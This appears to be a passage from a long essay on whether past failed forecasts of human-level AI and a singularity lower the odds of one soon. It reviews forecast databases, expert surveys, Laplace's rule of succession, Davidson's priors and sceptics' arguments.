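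Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier criteria. Neither question has been resolved, and forecasters have postponed both dates.

| Question | Earlier median | Median in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 11 December 2026 (forecast in December 2024) | 3 September 2027 |
| General AI | 4 April 2030 (forecast in February 2025) | 8 November 2030 |

The earlier medians come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Delays of seven and nine months are surprising because AI beat most forecasts in that period, although the mid-2026 figures came before the autumn's mathematical results.

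The criteria may partly explain this. A system that could do every kind of office work and research would still not count as general AI if it couldn't assemble the model car. Someone also has to organise the two-hour test, so the forecast date depends partly on when that happens. AI companies have little reason to pay for a test when their customers care about other things.

Fixed criteria can also be too easy to meet. A Manifold user worried that a system unable to develop new abilities for itself might satisfy the Metaculus question without being what people mean by AGI. Traders in the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76%, but only seven people had traded, so the number means little. The creator will settle the market based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the AI effect could easily influence the result.

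## What collections of AI forecasts show about forecasters

People remember Simon, Good and Kurzweil partly because their forecasts were bold, so their record may not be typical. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a broader set of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers working for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had gathered from publications going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

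### From statements to dates

The 95 forecasts came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median answer. Some forecasts were only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, and he left those dates unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common.

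The date assigned to a forecast can depend heavily on how its wording is interpreted. Good's 1965 forecast becomes 2000 if "within the twentieth century" is read as a deadline, but 1982 if it is read as a range starting in 1965 and dated by its midpoint. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that the midpoint rule can also put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" half a century apart, though people probably mean much the same by both.

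The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were later than 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that the forecasts were poor. They had expected poor forecasts because experts tend to do best at repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that kind of feedback.

They also distinguished hard work from new ideas. People can usually estimate how long hard work will take. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. It is much harder to predict when someone will come up with a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts like Moravec's treat AI as a matter of building enough hardware, so they work only if no new ideas are needed, and forecasters often didn't address whether that was true.

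### Always 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. One is that researchers always predict AI in 15 to 25 years because a date in that range makes their work seem important, and they may have retired by the time it passes.

Of the 95 forecasts, 62 were classed as expert and 33 as non-expert, though this classification later proved mistaken. AI was predicted to be 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). This range was the most common, but almost two-thirds of all the forecasts fell outside it, so forecasters tend to say "about 20 years" but don't always do so.

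Repeating "20 years" isn't necessarily a mistake either. If a breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening each year, the median wait is about 23 years, and after a decade without one, the median remaining wait is still about 23 years. But forecasters who gave the same answer whatever happened in AI research would be ignoring evidence.

The other explanation is the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly named in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. In the version Armstrong and Sotala tested, forecasters expect AI towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About that many would do so by chance if the gaps between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death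 were spread evenly over 50 years.

AI Impacts also checked whether older people predicted shorter waits, as the law implies they would. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, practically zero. Kelly's broader point, that people expect the singularity within their lifetimes, could still be right, because a 40-year-old who says "20 years" probably expects to live to see it, even if they chose the number without thinking about death.

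### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, so expertise seemed to add nothing. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The spreadsheet's "expert authority" column apparently marked forecasts that relied on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. The spreadsheet didn't record whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups.

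Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the kind of person who made them. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they clearly don't all predict the same dates. This removes the evidence that expertise doesn't affect the dates people predict, though it doesn't show that experts' dates are more accurate. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

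Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed with the rest. They found that both groups predicted similar waits for AI, and inferred that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that forecasts with short waits fail first, so failed forecasts should differ from the rest.

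Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and it never arrives. By the end of 2010, three groups of 10-year forecasts, two groups of 20-year forecasts and one group of 30-year forecasts have failed. The 10-year forecasts make up half of the failures but a third of all forecasts, even though people made the same mix of forecasts each time. If the failures instead have the same mix as the whole collection, later forecasters must have predicted long waits less often than earlier ones.

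A direct comparison of old and new forecasts avoids this problem. AI Impacts found that people predicted similar waits before and after 2000, but most of the forecasts were made within 20 years of each other, so the result is weak evidence about longer trends. The six forecasts from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six predicted waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which had a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance. Computer scientists polled in 1972 were more cautious, so the founders who published dates were probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

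### A small circle of forecasters

AI Impacts also cleaned up the database. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeat forecasts that the same person had made within ten years, and added some that were missing, which left 65. Muehlhauser then looked at who had made them:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as the Extropians'.
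- 23 came from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.
- 19 came from everyone else. (Muehlhauser's page gives 29, but the total of 65 leaves only 19.)

Three groups made 46 of the 65 forecasts (71%), and many people in these groups influenced each other. Yudkowsky, for example, calculated his 1997 date from other people's forecasts. If 18 futurists who read each other's emails are all wrong, their errors are much weaker evidence than 18 independent errors would be.

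Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a forum created by the same institute that paid for the database. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, such as in machine learning, would have found quite different forecasts.

The collection contains only three forecasts that individuals made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three compared computing power with the brain. The collection misses some forecasts, including Solomonoff's from 1985, but Muehlhauser's reading of the field's history suggests that few were made in this period. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly by selling expert systems, and the excitement was about those products rather than human-level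 AI.

Many researchers in that period were trying to lower expectations. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott warned that disappointment could bring on an "AI winter", and Muehlhauser traces the term to that panel. The field's founders had promised human-level machines, but few people did so for the next twenty years, until a mostly different group started again. Sceptics are therefore wrong to think that AI researchers have made such promises continuously since the 1950s.

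### How expert surveys moved

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask, instead of waiting for people to publish a date. Grace has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. She asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they could do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50%.

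| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In three surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The wait would have stayed the same if AI were always predicted to be equally far away. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* suggests that a fourth survey, in 2024, continued the trend.

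The dates are less reliable than the trend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two columns should nearly agree, but they are between 69 and 104 years apart. The wording of the question also mattered. In 2023, researchers who named the year when the chance would reach 50% expected to wait 17 years, while those who gave the chance for particular years implied a wait of 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that choosing how to combine the answers also requires judgement. Grace asked nearly identical questions each time, so these problems don't explain why the date moved.

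The answers about particular tasks are also hard to reconcile with the overall date. Researchers later pushed back their estimates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, even as they moved their estimate for human-level AI earlier. Some of their original estimates were good. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* praises their 2016 estimate that AI would write high school history essays by about 2023. But they were also 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds, which it hadn't done by the time Asterisk checked.

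Only 15% of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 took part, so enthusiasts could have skewed the result toward earlier dates. Her *FAQ* reports a bias toward later dates, because people who had studied in Asia tended to expect human-level AI sooner but were less likely to respond.

A different panel still expected a long wait in the spring of 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Dropping that assumption makes both dates later. For experts, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The panel used its own definition of AGI, so its dates can't simply be added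 to the trend in Grace's surveys, and it answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

### Why bold forecasts spread

Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in 150 years, and a publisher has more reason to print it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people tend to state opinions they think others don't share, which favours surprising dates, including some very late ones.

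Optimists are also more likely to become AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, 29 of the 41 public forecasts since 2000 come from AI researchers. Of those, 13 come from AGI researchers, whose median date is about two decades earlier than that of the other AI researchers. Some of that difference could reflect better knowledge rather than selection for optimism, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

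People repeat the bold forecasts and often make them bolder. As described earlier, lists of failed predictions contain errors about Minsky, Moravec, Vinge and Yudkowsky, and these errors all favour early dates. Hardly anyone quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that the period before machines could do much thinking alone might last 10 years or 500.

Collectors add their own bias if they record only people who say that AI will arrive. An early version of the database counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a forecast, but not Kapor's. Even a careful collector can end up with this bias. If ten people write books about life in 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others may have no reason to.

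To estimate the size of these publication biases, AI Impacts compared public forecasts with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave later dates, but by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. That difference is too small to explain the founders' errors, since Simon's 1980 deadline would still have been too early with ten years added.

Another problem with public lists of AI predictions is that they score only settled forecasts. The AI Prophecy Index calculates its hit rate this way, and so does AI Forecast Ledger, which leaves out six open forecasts, three of which it considers on track. Until someone builds human-level AI, every settled forecast of its arrival must have failed.

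These lists also tend to leave out people who underestimated AI progress, although Todd found that this was recently the more common mistake. The 2024 survey's late date for a mathematical breakthrough, for example, is less interesting to read about than a deadline set by a billionaire.

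## How far past failures lower the odds of a near singularity

The sceptics' inductive argument, which reasons from past forecasts to current ones, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every clear forecast of human-level AI or a singularity whose date has passed was wrong.
2. Current forecasts resemble the old ones in the ways that matter.
3. If every past member of a group failed, a similar new member will probably fail.
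4. So the current forecasts will probably fail.

The first premise is true. Forecasters usually dispute the second. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, for example, Karnofsky replies that there was only one real wave of excessive forecasts of human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, so the record is more limited than it sounds. The third premise is reasonable, but "probably" could mean 55% or 99.9%, and the argument is hard to assess until someone specifies the probability.

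### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to estimate the odds is Laplace's rule of succession, the same rule that gave the odds for fusion power and flying cars. If something has succeeded s times in n trials, the rule estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/(n + 2) when there have been no successes.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the rule with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball at random and marks where it stops. Each later ball succeeds if it stops to the left of the mark. If n balls have all stopped to the right, the next ball succeeds only if it stops to the left of all n + 1 earlier balls. Each of the n + 2 balls is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the new ball's chance of success is 1/(n + 2). The random position of the mark represents complete ignorance about the success rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

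To apply the rule to AI, we have to decide what a trial is.

| Trial | Failures so far | What the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast | 10 | 1/12 (8%) that the next forecast comes true |
| An independent forecast | 3 | 1/5 (20%) that the next forecast comes true |
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 10/81 (12%) that the machine arrives in the next ten years |

The ten forecasts could be four by Good, two by Yudkowsky, and one each by Simon, Minsky, Moravec and Musk. They are not independent, because some have the same author and people working in the same period shared many assumptions. If they amount to three independent forecasts, the chance rises from 1/12 to 1/5.

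Counting forecasts has a worse problem, which is that the rule ignores their deadlines. It gives the same 1/12 to a forecast for next year and a forecast for 2100. Counting years avoids this. After 70 failed years, the chance of another failure is 71/72, then 72/73 the year after, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

which leaves 10/81 for a success.

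The choice of a year as the unit is arbitrary. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have both seen ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After T years without a success, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). For AI, after 70 years without success, the chance of none in the next ten is 70/80, so the chance of success is 12.5%. Counting each decade as one trial gives 11%, so after 70 years the unit hardly matters.

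The rule's starting point matters more. Before any trials, it assigns success a probability of 1/2. In 1956 it would therefore have put the chance of human-level AI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon's forecast of twenty years.

The rule also gives no probability to success never coming, because after 70 failures the chance of no success in the next m years is 71/(71 + m), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses a variant by the biologist Haldane that sets aside some probability for that outcome. Both faults make Laplace's rule overstate the chance of AI soon, so sceptics can fairly argue for a number lower than 12%.

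### Davidson's starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to fix the rule. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received only a yearly report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

His main change was to replace the 50% chance of success in the first year with something more realistic. For an ambitious goal that a serious scientific field is pursuing, he preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). (A further input controls how fast failures lower the estimate. This is the version he used most.)

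Counting through the end of 2026, there are 70 failed years, so the chance for 2027 is 1/370, and the chance for the ten years to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. That is much lower than the 12% from Laplace's rule, almost entirely because this method starts from a lower chance. In 1956 it would have given the first ten years a chance of 10/309, or 3.2%, so 70 years of failure have lowered the ten-year chance by only about 0.6 percentage points.

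Davidson uses an example about rain to show why past failures matter less to someone who already expected them. Suppose you arrive in an unfamiliar country and it stays dry for ten days. If you initially thought the chance of rain was 1 in 2 each day, your estimate should fall to 1 in 12. If you started at 1 in 50, it should fall only to 1 in 60, because you expected ten dry days anyway. Likewise, a sceptic who always thought AI would be very hard to build learns little from its failure to arrive. Their low estimate comes mostly from that initial belief, which they need to justify on grounds other than the past failures.

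Davidson also defined trials in other ways. The effort going into AI has grown quickly, so a year in the 2020s may deserve more weight than a year in the 1960s. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and in another it is a 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system.

| Trial | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
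|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 2.6% |
| 1% more research, growing 11% a year | 8% | 5% |
| 1% more computing | 7–13% | 4–10% |

*The last column applies Davidson's method to the years since 2020, with his central first-year chance of 1 in 300.*

The computing row needs a newer growth figure. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports Epoch AI data showing that computing for the leading systems is growing 3.6-fold a year. Six years at that rate is a 2,200-fold increase, about as much as Davidson's cautious case allowed by 2036. The 10% is based on the assumption that this rate continues for another ten years, a further 370,000-fold increase that would be very hard to power or pay for. The 4% is based on computing growing only a hundredfold.

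Davidson's overall estimate, which averages several versions and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He calculated that this would fall to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025, and another year without it lowers the estimate to about 4%. Most of that fall is because the forecast covered 16 years in 2020 and covers ten now.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless, because AI research has no clear first trial and so no sensible first-trial chance of success. Davidson agrees that research isn't really a series of dice rolls. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's, as long as they didn't assume how many steps were left.

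That last condition is the method's biggest limitation, because the person in isolation doesn't know what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Today it probably makes them too low, since the person hasn't heard about this year's mathematical results. The 3–10% in the table is a reasonable starting point before looking at the technology.

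### Three explanations for seventy quiet years

Laplace and Davidson both spread their uncertainty over many possible success rates. It is easier to see what the record can and can't tell us with just three hypotheses:

- **Never or very late.** Nobody will build human-level AI this century.
- **Constant chance.** Each year since 1956 has had a 2% chance of producing it.
- **Threshold.** It is impossible until computing reaches a certain level, around 2030, and likely soon afterwards.

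Suppose we first give each hypothesis a probability of one third. We then multiply each by the probability of 70 years without human-level AI if that hypothesis is true. This is 100% for "never" and "threshold", and 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%, for the constant chance. Dividing each result by the total gives the new probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of 70 quiet years | After |
|---|---|---|---|
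| Never or very late | 33% | 100% | 45% |
| Constant chance | 33% | 24% | 11% |
| Threshold | 33% | 100% | 45% |

The record makes only the constant chance less likely. "Never" and "threshold" were equally likely before and still are, since they disagree only about the future. In this example, the quiet years therefore support both the sceptic and the believer.

The odds of success in the next ten years have also gone up. In 1956, only the constant-chance hypothesis allowed for success within a decade, so the odds were about 6%. If the threshold hypothesis implies arrival by 2036, the odds are now about 47%.

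The 47% figure deserves little weight because it follows from giving the threshold hypothesis a third of the probability at the start. Someone who initially gave that hypothesis 5%, the constant-chance hypothesis 35% and "never" 60% would now put the ten-year chance at about 9%.

A sceptic can also object that the threshold is suspiciously convenient, since forecasters have named thresholds before and 2030 looks good partly because it hasn't happened yet. To account for this, suppose the threshold hypothesis starts with its third of the probability spread evenly over ten dates, one per decade from 1960 to 2050, and the machine arrives promptly at whichever date is the true threshold. By 2026 seven of those dates have failed. The hypothesis falls from 33% to 19%, "never" rises to 65%, and the 2030 version gets only 6%.

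Failed predictions count against the general idea that enough computing power will bring human-level AI, because human-level AI could have arrived on many earlier dates. How much they count against 2030 depends on whether there is a good reason to choose 2030 over 1990. Moravec and Yudkowsky also had reasons for their dates, but they had to guess how computing power relates to ability, while current forecasters can measure some of that relationship.

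Other evidence can separate hypotheses that the passage of time without a singularity can't. If this year's mathematical results were three times as likely under "threshold" as under "never", even odds between the two would become three to one in favor of "threshold". People will disagree about that ratio, but their disagreement will be over evidence about AI.

### Radioactive decay

Forecasters can reasonably keep saying "20 years" if the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year, is constant. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate. Promethium-145 has a half-life of about 18 years, so an atom of it lasts another 25 years on average, even if it has already lasted a century.

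But this defence of the forecasters weakens with time. If "20 years" means a 50% chance within 20 years, then 70 years without success is three and a half half-lives, and the chance of waiting that long is only 9%. Physicists don't change their estimate of promethium's decay rate when one atom takes a long time to decay, because they have measured the rate on huge numbers of other atoms. Nobody has measured a rate for AI, so a long wait is a reason to think the rate is lower than the forecasters assumed.

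An open-minded forecaster using Laplace's rule would put the median remaining wait at roughly the time already spent waiting, which was about 10 years in 1966 and is about 70 years now. Davidson distrusts this reasoning because it also implies that a building finished a month ago will probably stand for only another month or so. But he agrees that the expected wait should grow with each year of failure.

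The comparison with radioactive decay doesn't help people who named fixed dates. A constant hazard rate spreads the probability over many decades, so nobody who believed in one could have been confident of a narrow range of years. A physicist who predicted that a particular atom would decay in 1978, and later changed the date to 1994, would misunderstand radioactivity, and Good made much the same mistake with his ultraintelligent machine.

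### Why the list contains only failures

Until an event happens for the first time, every forecast of it whose deadline has passed is a failure. On 16 December 1903, the day before the Wright brothers flew, for example, every forecast of powered flight by an earlier date had failed.

Suppose human-level AI will certainly arrive in 2030, and that every year since 1956 someone has predicted it within five years. By the end of 2026, 66 of these predictions have failed and none has come true. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 68 chance of coming true. Yet every prediction made from 2025 on will come true.

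Sevilla and Erdil, discussing pandemics, describe the general principle that an outcome carries no information if it was certain to be in the data. If a researcher starts the data at the first recorded pandemic, the data must contain at least one, so the researcher shouldn't count that one when estimating how common pandemics are.

The failures on a list of AI forecasts are not evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, because a list drawn up in 2026 will show no successes whether it arrives in 2030 or never. The 70 years that have passed without it are evidence, because it could have arrived in that time. Once we have counted those years, counting the forecasts adds nothing about the technology. If a thousand people had predicted human-level AI by 2000 instead of ten, all thousand forecasts would have failed at once, and Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of success,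 even though human-level AI would be no further away.

Collectors can make a list look worse by choosing bold forecasts, but this effect would remain even if they recorded every forecast ever made.

### Rocks and coffee

Scott Alexander has written two replies to people who reason from false alarms. One, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, is about rules of thumb that almost always work. In its example, a security guard hears noises every night, and it is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it could do his job. A futurist who answers every prediction with "nothing ever changes" is just as easy to replace, despite an excellent record.

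The essay's best example is a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes think the lava looks odd and raise the alarm, while their rivals secretly consult a rock whose answer is always "no". After each false alarm the queen promotes the rivals, and when the volcano erupts 500 years later, nobody is left who looks at the lava.

With those odds, the chance of 500 years without an eruption is about 61%. The rivals' perfect record was therefore the most likely outcome, and it doesn't show whether they knew anything about volcanoes.

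Alexander also warns against counting the same rule of thumb twice. Suppose the rule that new inventions don't transform the world justifies 99.9% confidence that a particular invention won't. If ten experts agree, but all rely on that rule, their agreement adds nothing, so confidence should stay at 99.9% rather than rise to 99.999%. Ten sceptics who all cite Simon and Minsky are likewise making one argument.

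Alexander's essay shows that a sceptic's good record is weak evidence of expertise, since anyone can get one by always answering "no". It doesn't show that "no" is the wrong answer about a singularity, and Alexander doesn't claim it does. In his story everyone knows that the volcano exists and how often it erupts, but a singularity may be impossible.

In 2024 Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten, replying to the argument that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. LeCun and others have compared fears of AI to fears of coffee, according to algon33 in *The doomers were right*. Alexander's first answer is that people have also worried about things that did happen. He compares the argument to saying that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

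Alexander then considers a better version of the argument, in which the coffee story may be meant to remind people of many false alarms, such as the panic over violent video games. But people have also often worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol. The argument would need evidence that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and he doubts that anyone has shown this or could.

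How someone found the example also matters. If you know a person is looking for reasons Russia will win a war, hearing from them that Russia has good tanks should barely change your mind, because any large army is good at something. The same fact would be slightly stronger evidence if it came from a random sample.

Alexander makes the same criticism of his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to cite Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander used to find this persuasive, but it has the same form as the coffee argument: experts were wrong about one thing they called impossible, so they may be wrong about another. At most, it refutes the few people who are completely certain.

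These replies work well against the coffee comparison, but less well against the record of AI forecasts. Coffee has nothing to do with AI, while Good, Simon and Yudkowsky were all predicting roughly the machine that people are predicting now. Alexander was also defending the view that AI could be dangerous, which doesn't require predicting a date, so someone can accept everything in both essays and still doubt a forecast for 2027.

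### What sceptics can fairly claim

Sceptics make their best case when they use past failures to decide how much evidence a new forecast needs, rather than to estimate the technology's chances. Karnofsky compares this to a founder who claims that their startup will be the next Google. Most startups never come close, even when their founders expect them to, so it is the founder's job to explain what makes this one different, though they may have a good answer.

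The 10/81 probability from Laplace's rule means odds of about 7 to 1 against human-level AI in the next ten years. To reach even odds from there, a forecaster needs evidence that is 7 times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Starting from Davidson's 2.6%, the forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely. Reaching 90% confidence multiplies these factors by 9, to about 64 and 330.

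According to Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky thinks Davidson's work is mainly useful for rebutting the idea of "a giant burden of proof". He is right if the claim is that human-level AI is fairly likely within several decades, but a claim about a shorter period needs stronger evidence. To reach even odds of arrival in 2027 alone, the evidence would have to multiply the prior odds by 71 under Laplace's rule and by 369 under Davidson's.

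The record is also good evidence against confident predictions, even though any list made before the first success will contain only failures. If three independent forecasters each give a 90% chance of a singularity by different dates, and each has allowed for the earlier failures, the chance that all three dates pass without one should be 0.1%. If each gives 10%, it should be 73%. If 90% confidence were justified, the list would have ended long ago. Past failures are therefore a good reason to distrust someone who is nearly sure of a singularity by 2027, but little reason to distrust someone who gives it a 10% chance.

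Hanson makes a stronger argument from history, about jobs instead of singularity dates. In a review for Reason, he says that leading academics warned in the 1960s that machines would soon make people replaceable. A similar wave of concern in the 1980s led him to leave his physics course for nine years of AI research. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* quotes his conclusion that machines have displaced workers at "a pretty slow & steady rate". His argument avoids the only-failures effect because that rate could have risen during any of those waves of concern and didn't. It is also easy to test, since a sharp and lasting rise in the rate would count against it.

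Other sceptics' arguments don't depend on the failed predictions. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway self-improvement improbable. One of his reasons is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them improve the method by which they learned, and people still had to do that work. AI systems now do a growing share of it, so the argument is weaker than it was.

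## Whether the failures are evidence about the technology or about the forecasters

Walsh's doubts about runaway self-improvement would be just as strong if nobody had ever predicted a date for it. We can still learn something about the technology from the missed dates, but how much depends on where each one came from. The table compares the main forecasts whose dates have passed.

| Event forecast | Date | Source of the date | Outcome | What the miss counts against |
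|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | Early success with small problems | Happened in 1997 | The belief that the same methods would work on large problems |
| Machines can do any work people can (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Early success with small problems | Hasn't happened | The belief that the same methods would work on large problems |
| Population becomes infinite (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) | 13 November 2026 | Growth law fitted to 24 population estimates | About 8.3 billion people | The growth law |
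| Ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1965) | 2000 | Opinion | Nobody built one | Good's guess |
| Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | About 1997 | Opinion | Not solved by then | Minsky's guess |
| Singularity (Yudkowsky, 1996) | 2021 | Year when computers would match the brain | Computers were fast enough, but no singularity | The assumption that ability follows computing power |
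| Singularity (Yudkowsky, 1997) | 2008 | Supposed trend in other people's forecasts | No singularity | Yudkowsky's guess |
| Robots with minds like a lizard's do household chores (Moravec, 1999) | 2010 | Growth of computing power | Computers were fast enough, but no such robots | The assumption that ability follows computing power |
| AI smarter than any one human (Musk, 2024) | End of 2025 | Rapid growth of AI hardware | Hadn't happened | Musk's guess |

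### Broken models and bad guesses

The population law is the clearest case of a model that failed, because it stopped fitting before the population had doubled from its 1960 level. It would be unfair to blame it just for predicting infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that people who use such equations expect them to stop matching reality before the infinite date. An equation can still be a good model if it holds over a wide range first.

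Moravec's assumption that ability follows computing power also failed, since computers reached the expected power without gaining the expected abilities. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a similar point about transistors. The best chips had 3,500 of them in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

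Thorstad also cites research finding that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess result is weaker evidence than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

He challenged believers to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The length of the tasks AI can complete may be one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems could manage only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023, and that the best now complete some that take human experts hours or days.

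Minsky, Good and Musk gave no calculation that led to their dates, so their misses count mainly against their own judgement. Yudkowsky did calculate his 1997 date, but only from other people's forecasts. Simon's misses are more informative because he had working programs and expected their methods to carry over to larger problems. When the methods didn't carry over, researchers learned about the problems as well as about Simon's judgement.

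### Sixty years without an explosion

None of these failed predictions tests Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, because nobody had built such a machine by the predicted dates. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that there are "exactly zero instances" of an explosion sixty years after Good, and that this should make people more sceptical. But Good and his critics would both expect zero instances as long as there is no ultraintelligent machine.

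El Louadi has more relevant evidence about existing AI, which might be expected to show a weak version of the process. He argued in November 2025 that attempts at self-improvement produced small gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and that every major new design had come from people. He also noted that between 2021 and 2025, annual spending on research and development rose several-fold, to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

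The MMLU comparison is misleading because scores were already near the test's maximum. On FrontierMath, which left more room for improvement, the best score more than doubled within a year of his article. His point about who has the ideas is stronger, but it applies to AI that did very little research on its own. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

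### Harder than it looked

Even if none of the failed predictions directly tests whether an intelligence explosion is possible, they might share a cause that would also slow one down. The best evidence for this is what researchers found when they tried to build intelligent machines, rather than the missed dates themselves.

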